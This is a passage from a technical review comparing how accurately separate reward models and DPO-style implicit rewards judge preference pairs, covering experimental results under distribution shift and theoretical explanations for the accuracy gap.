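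Each curve comes from a single run, and none of these margins covers variation between training runs. In another experiment in the same work, Tang and colleagues saved the data from an online run and fed it to a fresh policy in the original order, which should have reproduced the run exactly. Losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. Even when the data matched token for token, small numerical differences, which they attributed to the hardware, grew during training and sometimes made the losses visibly different by the end, although the final policies performed about equally well. A single run can't show how much the accuracy curves would vary in the same way.

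There is some evidence that accuracy varies less between runs than the loss might suggest. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which studies a different family of preference-training methods, averages its curves over five random seeds, and the confidence intervals on test accuracy are too narrow to see in its plots. This makes the single-run problem less worrying but doesn't remove it, because the set-up and models were different.

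### What else differs between the proxy and the policies

The proxy sees both responses together, while the sign rule scores each one separately. The experiment has no single-response reward model as a control, so more data would not show whether this difference explains the proxy's lead. Another possible reason, suggested by Tang and colleagues, is that predicting preferences through the likelihoods of whole responses may be a harder optimisation problem that generalises less well.

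The training recipes differ as well:

| | Proxy | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | log loss on the predicted preference | IPO loss, with a target margin of 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| End of training | when validation accuracy levels off | after 4,000 steps |

Each of these choices could favour the proxy as a judge. Its loss rewards confident, correct predictions, and its training stops based on validation accuracy. The IPO loss penalises a margin that overshoots the target even when the ranking is right, and nobody selected the policies for their accuracy. The comparison is reasonable for the models that developers would use in each kind of training, but it is weaker evidence about whether a policy's probabilities are inherently a poor source of judgments.

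*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) comes close to providing the missing control. Its experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models, on the summarisation task. The reward model scores one response at a time and differs from the policy only by an added linear layer. Both start from the same supervised checkpoint and are trained on the same preference data. The paper also includes an intermediate judge, a policy trained as a classifier without a reference policy, to separate the effect of the reference policy from the effect of using token probabilities.

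On held-out pairs from the same distribution, the reward model was the most accurate, followed by the policy without a reference and then the DPO policy. The order was the same across three training seeds. A separate model judged better even without seeing both responses at once, so that advantage cannot be the only reason why separate models do better. The experiment compared only reward models and offline policies as judges, not online policies. It did reproduce the gap that Tang and colleagues set out to explain. GPT-4o rated summaries from online DPO above those from offline DPO when both used the same optimiser and hyperparameters.

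The proxy may also score better than the policies because it shares errors with the golden model. Both are T5 preference models with the same input format and the same kind of loss, so both may overrate certain surface features, for example. The policies, which judge by likelihood, would be marked wrong wherever they didn't make the same error.

### Evidence from current models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the three-way comparison with current models. This matters because the T5 judges are small and old by today's standards, and Tang and colleagues warn that stronger models might change the conclusions. They did train policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but only to compare how well those policies write. The responses were also short, with a training limit of 128 tokens. The sign rule adds up one log-ratio per token, so in responses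 of a thousand tokens or more, wording differences unrelated to quality could affect the verdict much more.

The closest recent experiment is by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies online to write stories, with proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a golden model of 32 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. The proxies are generative reward models, which are language models that read both stories and write a verdict, in some versions after reasoning. In one comparison of training recipes, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the golden model on 83.2% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, up from 60.0% before training. The 83.2% is within the range Tang and colleagues reported for T5 proxies, although they reported training accuracy.

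The newer experiment has no reliable version of the stream test. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often the proxy and golden models agreed on the policy's stories as training went on. They refused to treat the resulting percentages as evidence because they could match the stored verdicts only by checkpoint and row order, without identifiers for individual prompts and responses. For current models, the work therefore gives the proxy's accuracy only at the start of online training. It gives no accuracy for offline or online policies, because it did not use them as judges.

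They share the concern about a golden model that resembles its proxies. One hypothesis they leave open is that, on unfamiliar outputs, fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of the models they started from. Judges from one family would then agree with each other more than with people. To check this, they propose comparing the golden model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on identical pairs from human writers and from early and late policies.

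Their figures also show that a judge's accuracy against a golden model only loosely constrains its accuracy against people. The golden model agreed with the ranking by Reddit votes on 79% of the validation pairs, and the judge that agreed with the golden model 83.2% of the time was tested on the same set of stories. That judge could match the votes on as few as 62% of pairs, if all its disagreements with the golden model fell where the golden model was right, or as many as 96%, if they all fell where the golden model was wrong. The T5 results have the same limitation, because a proxy that predicts the golden model's preferences better than a policy does may not predict human preferences better by the same margin.

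A comparison in mathematics suggests that the gap between separate and implicit judges can be small. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of reward model on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 base models. Each reward model then picked one solution from 4, 16 or 64 written by the supervised starting policy. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a DPO-trained judge that scored solutions by their log-ratio picked a correct one 46.7% of the time on average, against 47.3% for an explicit reward model. The gap was within one percentage point on all four base models.

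This is an easier test for the implicit judge than the stream. The solutions came from the same policy that produced the judges' training data, so there was no drift, and correctness in mathematics is less ambiguous than a preference between two summaries. The measure is also less sensitive than pairwise accuracy, because a good judge and a poor one will usually get the same result when most of the candidate solutions to a problem are correct, or none are.

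## Separate reward models and implicit rewards trained on the same data

The T5 experiments don't show why the proxy was more accurate than the policies, because the proxy scored both responses together while the policies scored them one at a time. A better-controlled test gives both judges the same starting model, the same training pairs and one response to score at a time, so that they differ mainly in how they calculate the score. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found that the separate reward model was more accurate under these conditions, but only on summarisation and without any distribution shift.

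### Early evidence from public models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 public models as judges, including classifiers (explicit reward models) and chat models trained with DPO. One part of the benchmark collects older test sets of preferences, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summarisation data. The best classifiers scored 71% to 75% on this part. Tulu 2, a family of DPO models, scored 48% with 7 billion parameters, 50% with 13 billion and 53% with 70 billion.

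Lambert and colleagues concluded that DPO models fail to generalise to these test sets and that their performance varies more. But on difficult chat comparisons, the largest Tulu 2 DPO model scored 60.5%, while Starling 34B, a strong classifier, scored 57.2%.

Public models differ in their training data as well as in how they compute a reward, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward calculation. Some of the classifiers had trained on data from the same sources as the older test sets, which gave them an advantage on those sets. Starling had not trained on such data and still scored 71%, so overlap can't explain the whole gap.

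### The same pairs for both judges

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same data. They started from three language models and trained on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chooses between responses from several language models; HH, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue; and votes by Chatbot Arena users. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training seeds.

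| Model | Training data | Own dataset, explicit | Own dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | HH | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
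| Gemma 7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | HH | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |

The two judges performed about equally on their own datasets. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, and its average accuracy over the nine rows was within 0.1 points of the implicit judge's. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in every row, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and won over 90% of the comparisons. Across these and two further tests described below, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit judge trailed by an average of 3 points and a maximum of 7 under distribution shift.

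The 90% figure appears to count wins on the average over the five other datasets. The explicit model leads less consistently on individual datasets. With Gemma 2B, it won 11 of 15 tests by as much as 5.0 points and lost the other four by at most 1.3. Two of the losses came when the models were trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, another chat dataset.

Held-out accuracy on the training dataset was a poor guide to which judge would be more accurate on other datasets. With Gemma 7B trained on HH, the implicit judge was 3.6 points more accurate than the separate reward model on HH but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets.

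### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Testing on another dataset changes the prompts, the responses and often the labellers at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma 2B. In one, they changed the prompts by training the judges on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of people labelled both sets of summaries.

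For the response test, they trained the judges on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. One was Meta's instruction-tuned release. The other had gone through iterative DPO, in which a policy repeatedly generates responses, a judge scores them, and the policy trains on the best and worst. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's original labelling protocol. The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit judge in both the prompt and response tests, although the results appear only in a chart, without exact accuracies.

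The response test imitates online training most closely, but only partially. It uses two sets of responses rather than a sequence from one training run. The two Llama models come from different publishers, so they may differ in more than iterative DPO, and neither is a later version of the policy that served as the implicit judge. The T5 stream test did follow one policy through training, but its proxy had the advantage of seeing both responses. The separate reward model did better in both experiments, so the result is less likely to be due to a flaw particular to one of them.

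### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared separate reward models with implicit rewards using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They distinguish token-level shifts, in which the responses keep their meaning but use different words, from domain shifts, in which the subject changes.

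For the token-level shift, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in UltraFeedback's test set or translate them into French or Spanish. For the domain shift, they used the maths and code pairs from RewardBench, and RewardMATH, a separate dataset of solutions to maths problems. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of judges trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
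|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit model averaged 66.5% accuracy under token-level shift, against 60.2% for the implicit judge. Under domain shift, the implicit judge was more accurate, at 72.0% against 62.1%. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model was more accurate with every starting model and every seed.

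Razin and colleagues describe the implicit judge as less robust to token-level shifts. In the chat results, it was less accurate than the explicit model on reworded responses, but rewording did not lower its accuracy by more. Paraphrasing lowered each judge's accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy considerably more than the implicit one's. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out pairs are already a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. On that view, token-level shift had already lowered the implicit judge's accuracy on the original responses.

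Judges trained on maths give much stronger evidence. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of judge scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which count as a token-level shift for these judges, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit judge 51.5%, barely better than guessing. When the subject changed to chat or code, the explicit model averaged 50.5% and the implicit judge 51.7%. The implicit judge did clearly better on code, scoring 74.0% against the explicit model's 60.4%, but both scored slightly below 50% on chat.

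Razin and colleagues also tested a generative judge, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. Trained on UltraFeedback, the judge was 71.4% accurate on the original pairs, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. All three figures are close to the explicit model's, so the explicit model's pattern doesn't depend on its linear output layer.

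Each test set contained only 200 pairs, and all models and seeds used the same pairs. The standard deviations in the results, mostly around 1 point or less, measure variation between seeds but not sampling error from the choice of test pairs. For a single judge with 75% accuracy, the margin of error from sampling is about 6 points. The gaps of 22 and 47 points on RewardBench maths are far too large to be sampling error, but the 3-point gap on French responses could be.

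### Parity or a gap on familiar data

The two experiments seem to disagree even without distribution shift, since Lin and colleagues found parity and Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points. They disagree less on UltraFeedback, the dataset both used, where the explicit models of Lin and colleagues led by 1.7 points on average. Lin and colleagues found parity overall because the implicit judge was often ahead on HH and Arena.

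Their search for good training settings also suggests that explicit reward models have a small but real advantage over DPO on UltraFeedback. With Gemma 7B, they tried six combinations of settings for the explicit model and twelve for DPO. Five of the six explicit models were more accurate than the best DPO model, which reached 80.5%.

The amount of data is the most likely reason why one gap is so much larger than the other:

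| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | about 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes through the data, explicit | 1 | 5 |
| Passes through the data, implicit | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate, explicit | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate, implicit | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| How they chose the settings | best validation accuracy for each judge | fixed, with checks on other values |

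Lin and colleagues' implicit judges averaged 78.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback, 14 points above those of Razin and colleagues. For explicit models, the difference was only about 5 points. The two studies also used different starting models, and Razin and colleagues removed long prompts and responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But this pattern is expected if an implicit judge needs many more examples than an explicit model to reach the same accuracy. An experiment that varied only the number of training pairs would test this directly.

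The learning rate and $\beta$ are less likely explanations. Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with Llama 3.1 8B at lower and higher values of both, and the ordering stayed the same.

Repeated passes over a small dataset may also matter. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, both kinds of judge ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly by the end of training, but judges that fit the same pairs equally well can still learn different things from them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which both kinds of judge started from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained on HH with randomised labels. The explicit model's loss on clean validation pairs stayed near the value for guessing. The implicit judge's loss rose, which means that it had fitted the random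 labels and was making confident mistakes on new pairs. Real preference labels are only partly noise, so the experiment identifies a risk for implicit judges but doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose in practice.

### Which judge handles a new domain better

The disagreement about domain shift is harder to resolve. Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar test datasets contain mostly chat, summaries and answers to general questions, while Razin and colleagues moved from chat to maths and code. The results don't support a simple rule that explicit models are more accurate under smaller shifts and implicit rewards under larger ones.

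Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma 2B judges on RewardBench, whose reasoning score gives equal weight to maths and code:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| HH | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |

When both were trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 11 points higher than the implicit judge. Weighting the results of Razin and colleagues in the same way gives 63% for the explicit model and 78% for the implicit judge, so the ranking reversed even though the dataset was the same and the test was nearly the same. Most of the difference comes from the explicit model, which scored about 20 points higher in the first experiment, where there was 50 times as much training data. The implicit judge scored about 7 points lower there.

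The Arena result fits this pattern. Arena is the smallest of the three datasets, with 22,000 pairs, and the only one on which the implicit judge did better than the explicit one. Perhaps an explicit model needs a large and varied dataset before its judgments generalize to reasoning, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to establish that.

RewardBench's maths test is also odd because, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, each pair sets a correct human-written solution against a faulty one from a language model. A judge can therefore score well or badly depending on which style it favours, without checking any mathematics. The results of Razin and colleagues seem to show this effect. An implicit judge trained on chat scored 73.7% on these pairs, while one trained on maths scored 51.5%. If the test measured mathematical judgment, training on maths should have helped. On RewardMATH,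 the other maths test for chat-trained judges, separate reward models and implicit judges tied.

The best remaining evidence for an advantage of implicit rewards comes from code, where the implicit reward was more accurate than the separate reward model after training on either chat or maths. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, which may favour implicit rewards because their scores depend directly on individual tokens.

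Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, provide independent support for implicit judges. In their benchmark's chat, maths and code pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses and one contains an error, so a judge can't succeed there by recognising the author. The safety pairs test whether a judge prefers refusals to harmful answers, which an uncensored Llama model wrote, and helpful answers to needless refusals. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A judge has to find the better answer in all nine combinations, including those in which the wrong answer looks more thorough. Liu and colleagues compared classifiers and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 family that had trained on the same preference data:

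| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, scored without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit judge won on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Maths and code make up half of the overall score, so this may be another case of implicit judges doing better outside chat, but the averages don't reveal which subjects produced the lead. The result also doesn't fully fit the idea that explicit models win once they have enough data, because each training set contained about 60,000 pairs.

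Liu and colleagues attribute the implicit judge's lead to the reference policy, because the judge's accuracy fell below the classifier's when they left the reference out. This is compatible with *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in which a policy trained without a reference judged better than a DPO policy. Liu and colleagues instead removed the reference from models that had been trained with one, so the remaining score was no longer the quantity that training had optimised.

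*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well judges handle diverse preferences, compared a reward model and a DPO policy from the Tulu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model again did better, both at ranking pairs and at picking the best of several responses, and its rankings were more consistent. The two models may not have been trained on the same preference pairs, so this is weaker evidence about the reward calculation itself than the matched experiments.

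## Why likelihood-based scores generalise differently

In the matched experiments, the two judges differed mainly in how they calculated a score. An explicit reward model converts the network's internal summary of the finished response into a number, while an implicit judge adds up log-probability ratios token by token.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that this difference has no effect in an ideal case. If both judges can express the same set of scores and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, they end up with the same scores, and a policy trained online against the reward model is identical to one trained offline on the pairs. This holds for any number of pairs, even if they cover few of the possible responses. A real gap must therefore arise because one kind of score is harder to represent, or because training settles on different scores for the two judges.

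Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that an implicit judge has to learn to write good responses, while a reward model only has to recognise them. The other is that an implicit judge's scores depend too heavily on particular words.

### Writing a good response and recognising one

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku puzzle. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares a reward model to checking an answer and a policy to producing one, and argues that the simpler of the two takes fewer examples to learn. One of its illustrations is a maze. A model can learn to judge routes just from examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall beat other routes, but to learn to walk the maze, it needs data that determines the best direction in every cell.

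A policy faces the same difficulty with text because it has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Leaving out the reference policy and setting $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's score for a partial response $y_{\le k}$ is

$$Q(x, y_{\le k}) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{\le k}} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

A reward model can score a mathematical proof by reading it. A policy can score the proof's first line correctly only by taking into account every proof that could follow from that line. Converting a policy into its implicit reward requires only a logarithm, but converting a reward into its optimal policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. By this argument, fitting an implicit reward to preference pairs is as hard as learning the policy.

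The claim that simpler functions take fewer examples to learn is less secure. In classical learning theory, the number of examples needed depends on how many functions a model can express, and that number is the same for both judges. The paper relies instead on evidence that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions without extra data. It doesn't measure how complex the reward or the policy is for any task.

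Its experiments do suggest that judging summaries takes little capacity. At picking the best summary from a set of candidates, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. All the models had between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. However, the same result would appear if the preference data limited all the reward models to about the same accuracy.

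The most distinctive evidence comes from two tasks chosen so that checking would be no easier than writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** The limit was 5 tokens instead of 53, so the policy had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the pairs. A round of online training raised the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point. On full summaries, online policies led offline ones by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size, although those online runs started from the supervised policy.
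- **Word overlap.** The preferred summary was the one with the higher ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording it reproduces in order. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement. A further pass of offline training brought a slight one, so the policy had not reached the highest possible score.

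Both results match the paper's prediction, but they concern the quality of policies. The paper doesn't report how accurately the judges ranked pairs on either task, so the gap in judging accuracy may or may not have closed too. The word-overlap result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the reward model failed to learn the metric and so gave the policy useless labels.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, applies the argument directly to implicit reward models. It claims that writing good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO loss. It also attributes DPO's limitations partly to the way DPO adjusts individual token probabilities, which it considers inefficient when the vocabulary is large and most tokens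 are rare. This second point is closer to the explanation based on particular words.

### Judging accurately without being able to write

Razin and colleagues reject the idea that an implicit judge has to be a good writer. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt, and call a judge a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit judge can be such a verifier even if

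$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

A policy can judge perfectly even though its chance of writing a correct response is at most a fixed multiple of the reference policy's. The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct response then scores exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one.

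Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts and $\delta = \beta$. The new policy solves it about 2.7 times in a trillion attempts, yet ranks every pair correctly as a judge. Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing length, showing that a policy that judges perfectly can still need impractically many attempts to sample a correct answer if the reference policy does.

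However, the multiple can be enormous. The definition of the implicit reward implies that any verifier with margin $\delta$ has odds of writing a correct response at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value in most of their experiments, a margin of 1 corresponds to a factor of about $10^{43}$. A policy that ranked every possible response correctly by that margin would almost always write correct answers, unless the reference policy's chance of writing one was around $10^{-43}$ or lower.

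An implicit judge can therefore generate poor responses if its margins are small compared with $\beta$, the reference policy almost never succeeds, or its accuracy doesn't extend to every possible response. It can still score highly on a test set in all three cases, because the test set contains only a tiny sample of the possible responses and accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin.

The theorem proves that such a judge exists, but not that training will produce one. To test whether it does, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained both judges on 1,000 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect ordering of 10 points. Both judges started from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

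| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | not applicable | 0 |

The results are averages over three training runs. Other learning rates, values of $\beta$ and network sizes gave similar results. The implicit judge's lead of 1.3 points is fewer than three test pairs, so the judges were about equally accurate. But if accurate judging depended on being able to write a correct answer, the implicit judge should have been clearly worse.

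The policies' score of zero is less informative than it looks. They made one attempt per prompt, or 3,600 over the three runs, and zero successes in that many attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.08%. A policy that wrote the 10 points in random order would probably also have scored zero, because a network with a single cycle has only 20 correct orderings out of 3,628,800. The policies may not even have learned to write a valid list, since they were trained only on preferences. Razin and colleagues report the number of correct cycles but not what the policies wrote instead.

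The test pairs may also have been easy. On average, each network had 17 of the 45 possible connections. If the incorrect orderings were random, a typical one used about six connections that didn't exist, and noticing one or two of them was enough to reject it. Incorrect orderings with only one missing connection would have been a harder test of checking.

The experiment still refutes the simple claim that an implicit judge must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. Implicit judges might still need more examples, but the experiment can't show this because both judges were almost perfect after 1,000 pairs. Comparing them after 50, 100 and 200 pairs would test it. The experiment also doesn't settle which training method produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why DPO policies often write worse responses than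 RLHF policies.

### How one training step changes each score

Their own explanation starts with how training a judge on one pair changes its score for a response outside that pair. A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. An output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts this representation into a score for each possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces the output matrix with a single row that produces the reward.

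Razin and colleagues simplify the analysis by assuming that hidden representations stay fixed, so that training changes only the explicit model's single row or the implicit judge's output matrix. They justify this by noting that reward models with a frozen network have performed competitively. In their experiments, however, they train every parameter.

Suppose the judge takes one gradient step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ for prompt $x$. For an explicit model, the score of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

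$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation after the model has read the prompt and the whole response. The factor $g = \sigma\big(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)\big)$ is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong answer, so the step is larger when the judge is more wrong. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions.

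The new response's score rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Its exact words matter only through that representation. Pretrained representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner should also score higher, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit judge, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \left( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{l,<l}} \big\rangle \right).$$

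The sums compare every token position $k$ in the new response with every position $l$ in the training response. At each position, the representation $h$ covers only the text before that token. The similarity of these representations still matters, but a coefficient now multiplies it. For a training response $v$, this coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_l] - \pi(y'_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid x', y'_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l}).$$

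The coefficient has four terms:

- The first is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The second subtracts the probability of the new token at the training token's position.
- The third subtracts the probability of the training token at the new token's position.
- The last adds the probability that the policy would pick the same token if it sampled once at each position.

The coefficient is always positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

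In an invented example, the policy gives one-word answers to a prompt. It answers "yes" half the time and "sure" half the time, and almost never "no" or "nope". It then takes one step on a pair in which "yes" beats "no". In this example, the explicit model has identical representations of length 1 for synonyms, and its representations of "yes" and "no" are at right angles. The table shows how each score changes, leaving out the factors that all rows in a column share.

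| Answer | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | +0.5 |
| sure | +1 | −0.5 |
| no | −1 | −1.5 |
| nope | −1 | −0.5 |

The explicit model learns that "sure" is better than "nope", although neither word was in the training pair. The implicit judge lowers the score of "sure" because probabilities must sum to 1, and raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from "sure", its main alternative. The score of "nope" falls by the same amount, so the implicit judge learns nothing new about which of the two is better.

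The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities summing to 1. Under the fixed-representation assumption, this would reduce $\rho$ to its first term. A step on "yes" would then leave "sure" unchanged instead of lowering it. But it would also leave "nope" unchanged, so the judge still couldn't rank the two words.

### When the words are new

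Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues extends this example to a full training run. It assumes fixed representations, training responses of exactly one token, a small enough learning rate, and a training set that both judges are able to rank perfectly. Under these conditions, both judges reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training, they behave very differently:

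- The implicit judge scores exactly 50% at every point in training, however good the representations are.
- After enough training, the explicit model ranks at least as many pairs correctly as a particular fixed rule does. This rule is the straight-line boundary that separates the representations of winners and losers in the training set by the widest margin.

The implicit judge fails because each token has its own row in the output matrix, and training changes only the rows of tokens that appear as responses. Two unseen tokens keep their original rows, so the log-odds between them stay the same as in the reference policy. Every such pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half right. The explicit model has one row for all responses, so what it learns from one token applies to every token with a similar representation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this transfer is correct, because the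 representations may not separate good unseen responses from bad ones.

The theorem applies only to one-token responses, where a new response has no words in common with the training responses. But a new response of several hundred tokens consists mostly of common words that appeared many times in training. An implicit judge can use those words, so the theorem doesn't predict 50% accuracy on ordinary text.

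The argument also depends on representations staying fixed. If training on "yes" and "no" also changes the prompt's representation, the scores of "sure" and "nope" can change even though their rows don't. The representation would move towards the row for "yes" and away from the row for "no", so "sure" would gain on "nope" if synonyms have similar rows. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds terms to their formulas, but argue from their experiments that these terms don't cancel the effect of token overlap.

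Very short responses could help distinguish between the two explanations. One-token responses require no planning, so *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts that a reward and a policy will be equally hard to learn. Under Theorem 2, however, the explicit model has an advantage in this case, provided the test uses unseen words. The experiment with two-word summaries came close to these conditions but measured only how good the policies were. Measuring how accurately the reward model and the policy judge short summaries, with familiar and unfamiliar words, would be a more direct test.

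### A reversal on paraphrased answers

Razin and colleagues also looked for reliance on particular words in a small controlled experiment. They used Persona, a dataset of prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The winning response always expressed agreement and the losing response disagreement, in one of a few fixed wordings:

| | Agreement (preferred) | Disagreement (rejected) |
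|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", followed by "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", followed by "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be", followed by "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", followed by "not really" or "nope" |

They trained judges from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. With the original wordings, both the explicit and implicit judges ranked every pair correctly on both sets of prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit judge was still 100% accurate, but the implicit judge's accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the test prompts.

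Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 2% means the implicit judge had learned a consistent rule that ranked the new wordings in the wrong order. Reversing its verdicts would have given 98% accuracy. The explicit model's starting representations already contained the information it needed to rank the paraphrased pairs. Before any reward training, the widest-margin rule from Theorem 2 ranked all of these pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models.

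Razin and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that raising a winner's score can lower the scores of responses with the same meaning. A simpler possibility is that the implicit judge learned to mark down responses that begin with "My", which would make it get almost every paraphrased pair backwards. In training, two of the four rejected responses begin with "My" and none of the preferred ones do. Among the paraphrases, both of those that express agreement begin with "My" and none of those that express disagreement do.

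The update formula supports this reading. The judge scores the first token with only the prompt as context, so training on a rejected response that starts with "My" directly lowers the score of every response to that prompt that starts with "My". Competition between synonyms does not by itself explain a reversal, because Theorem 2 predicts ties between unseen words.

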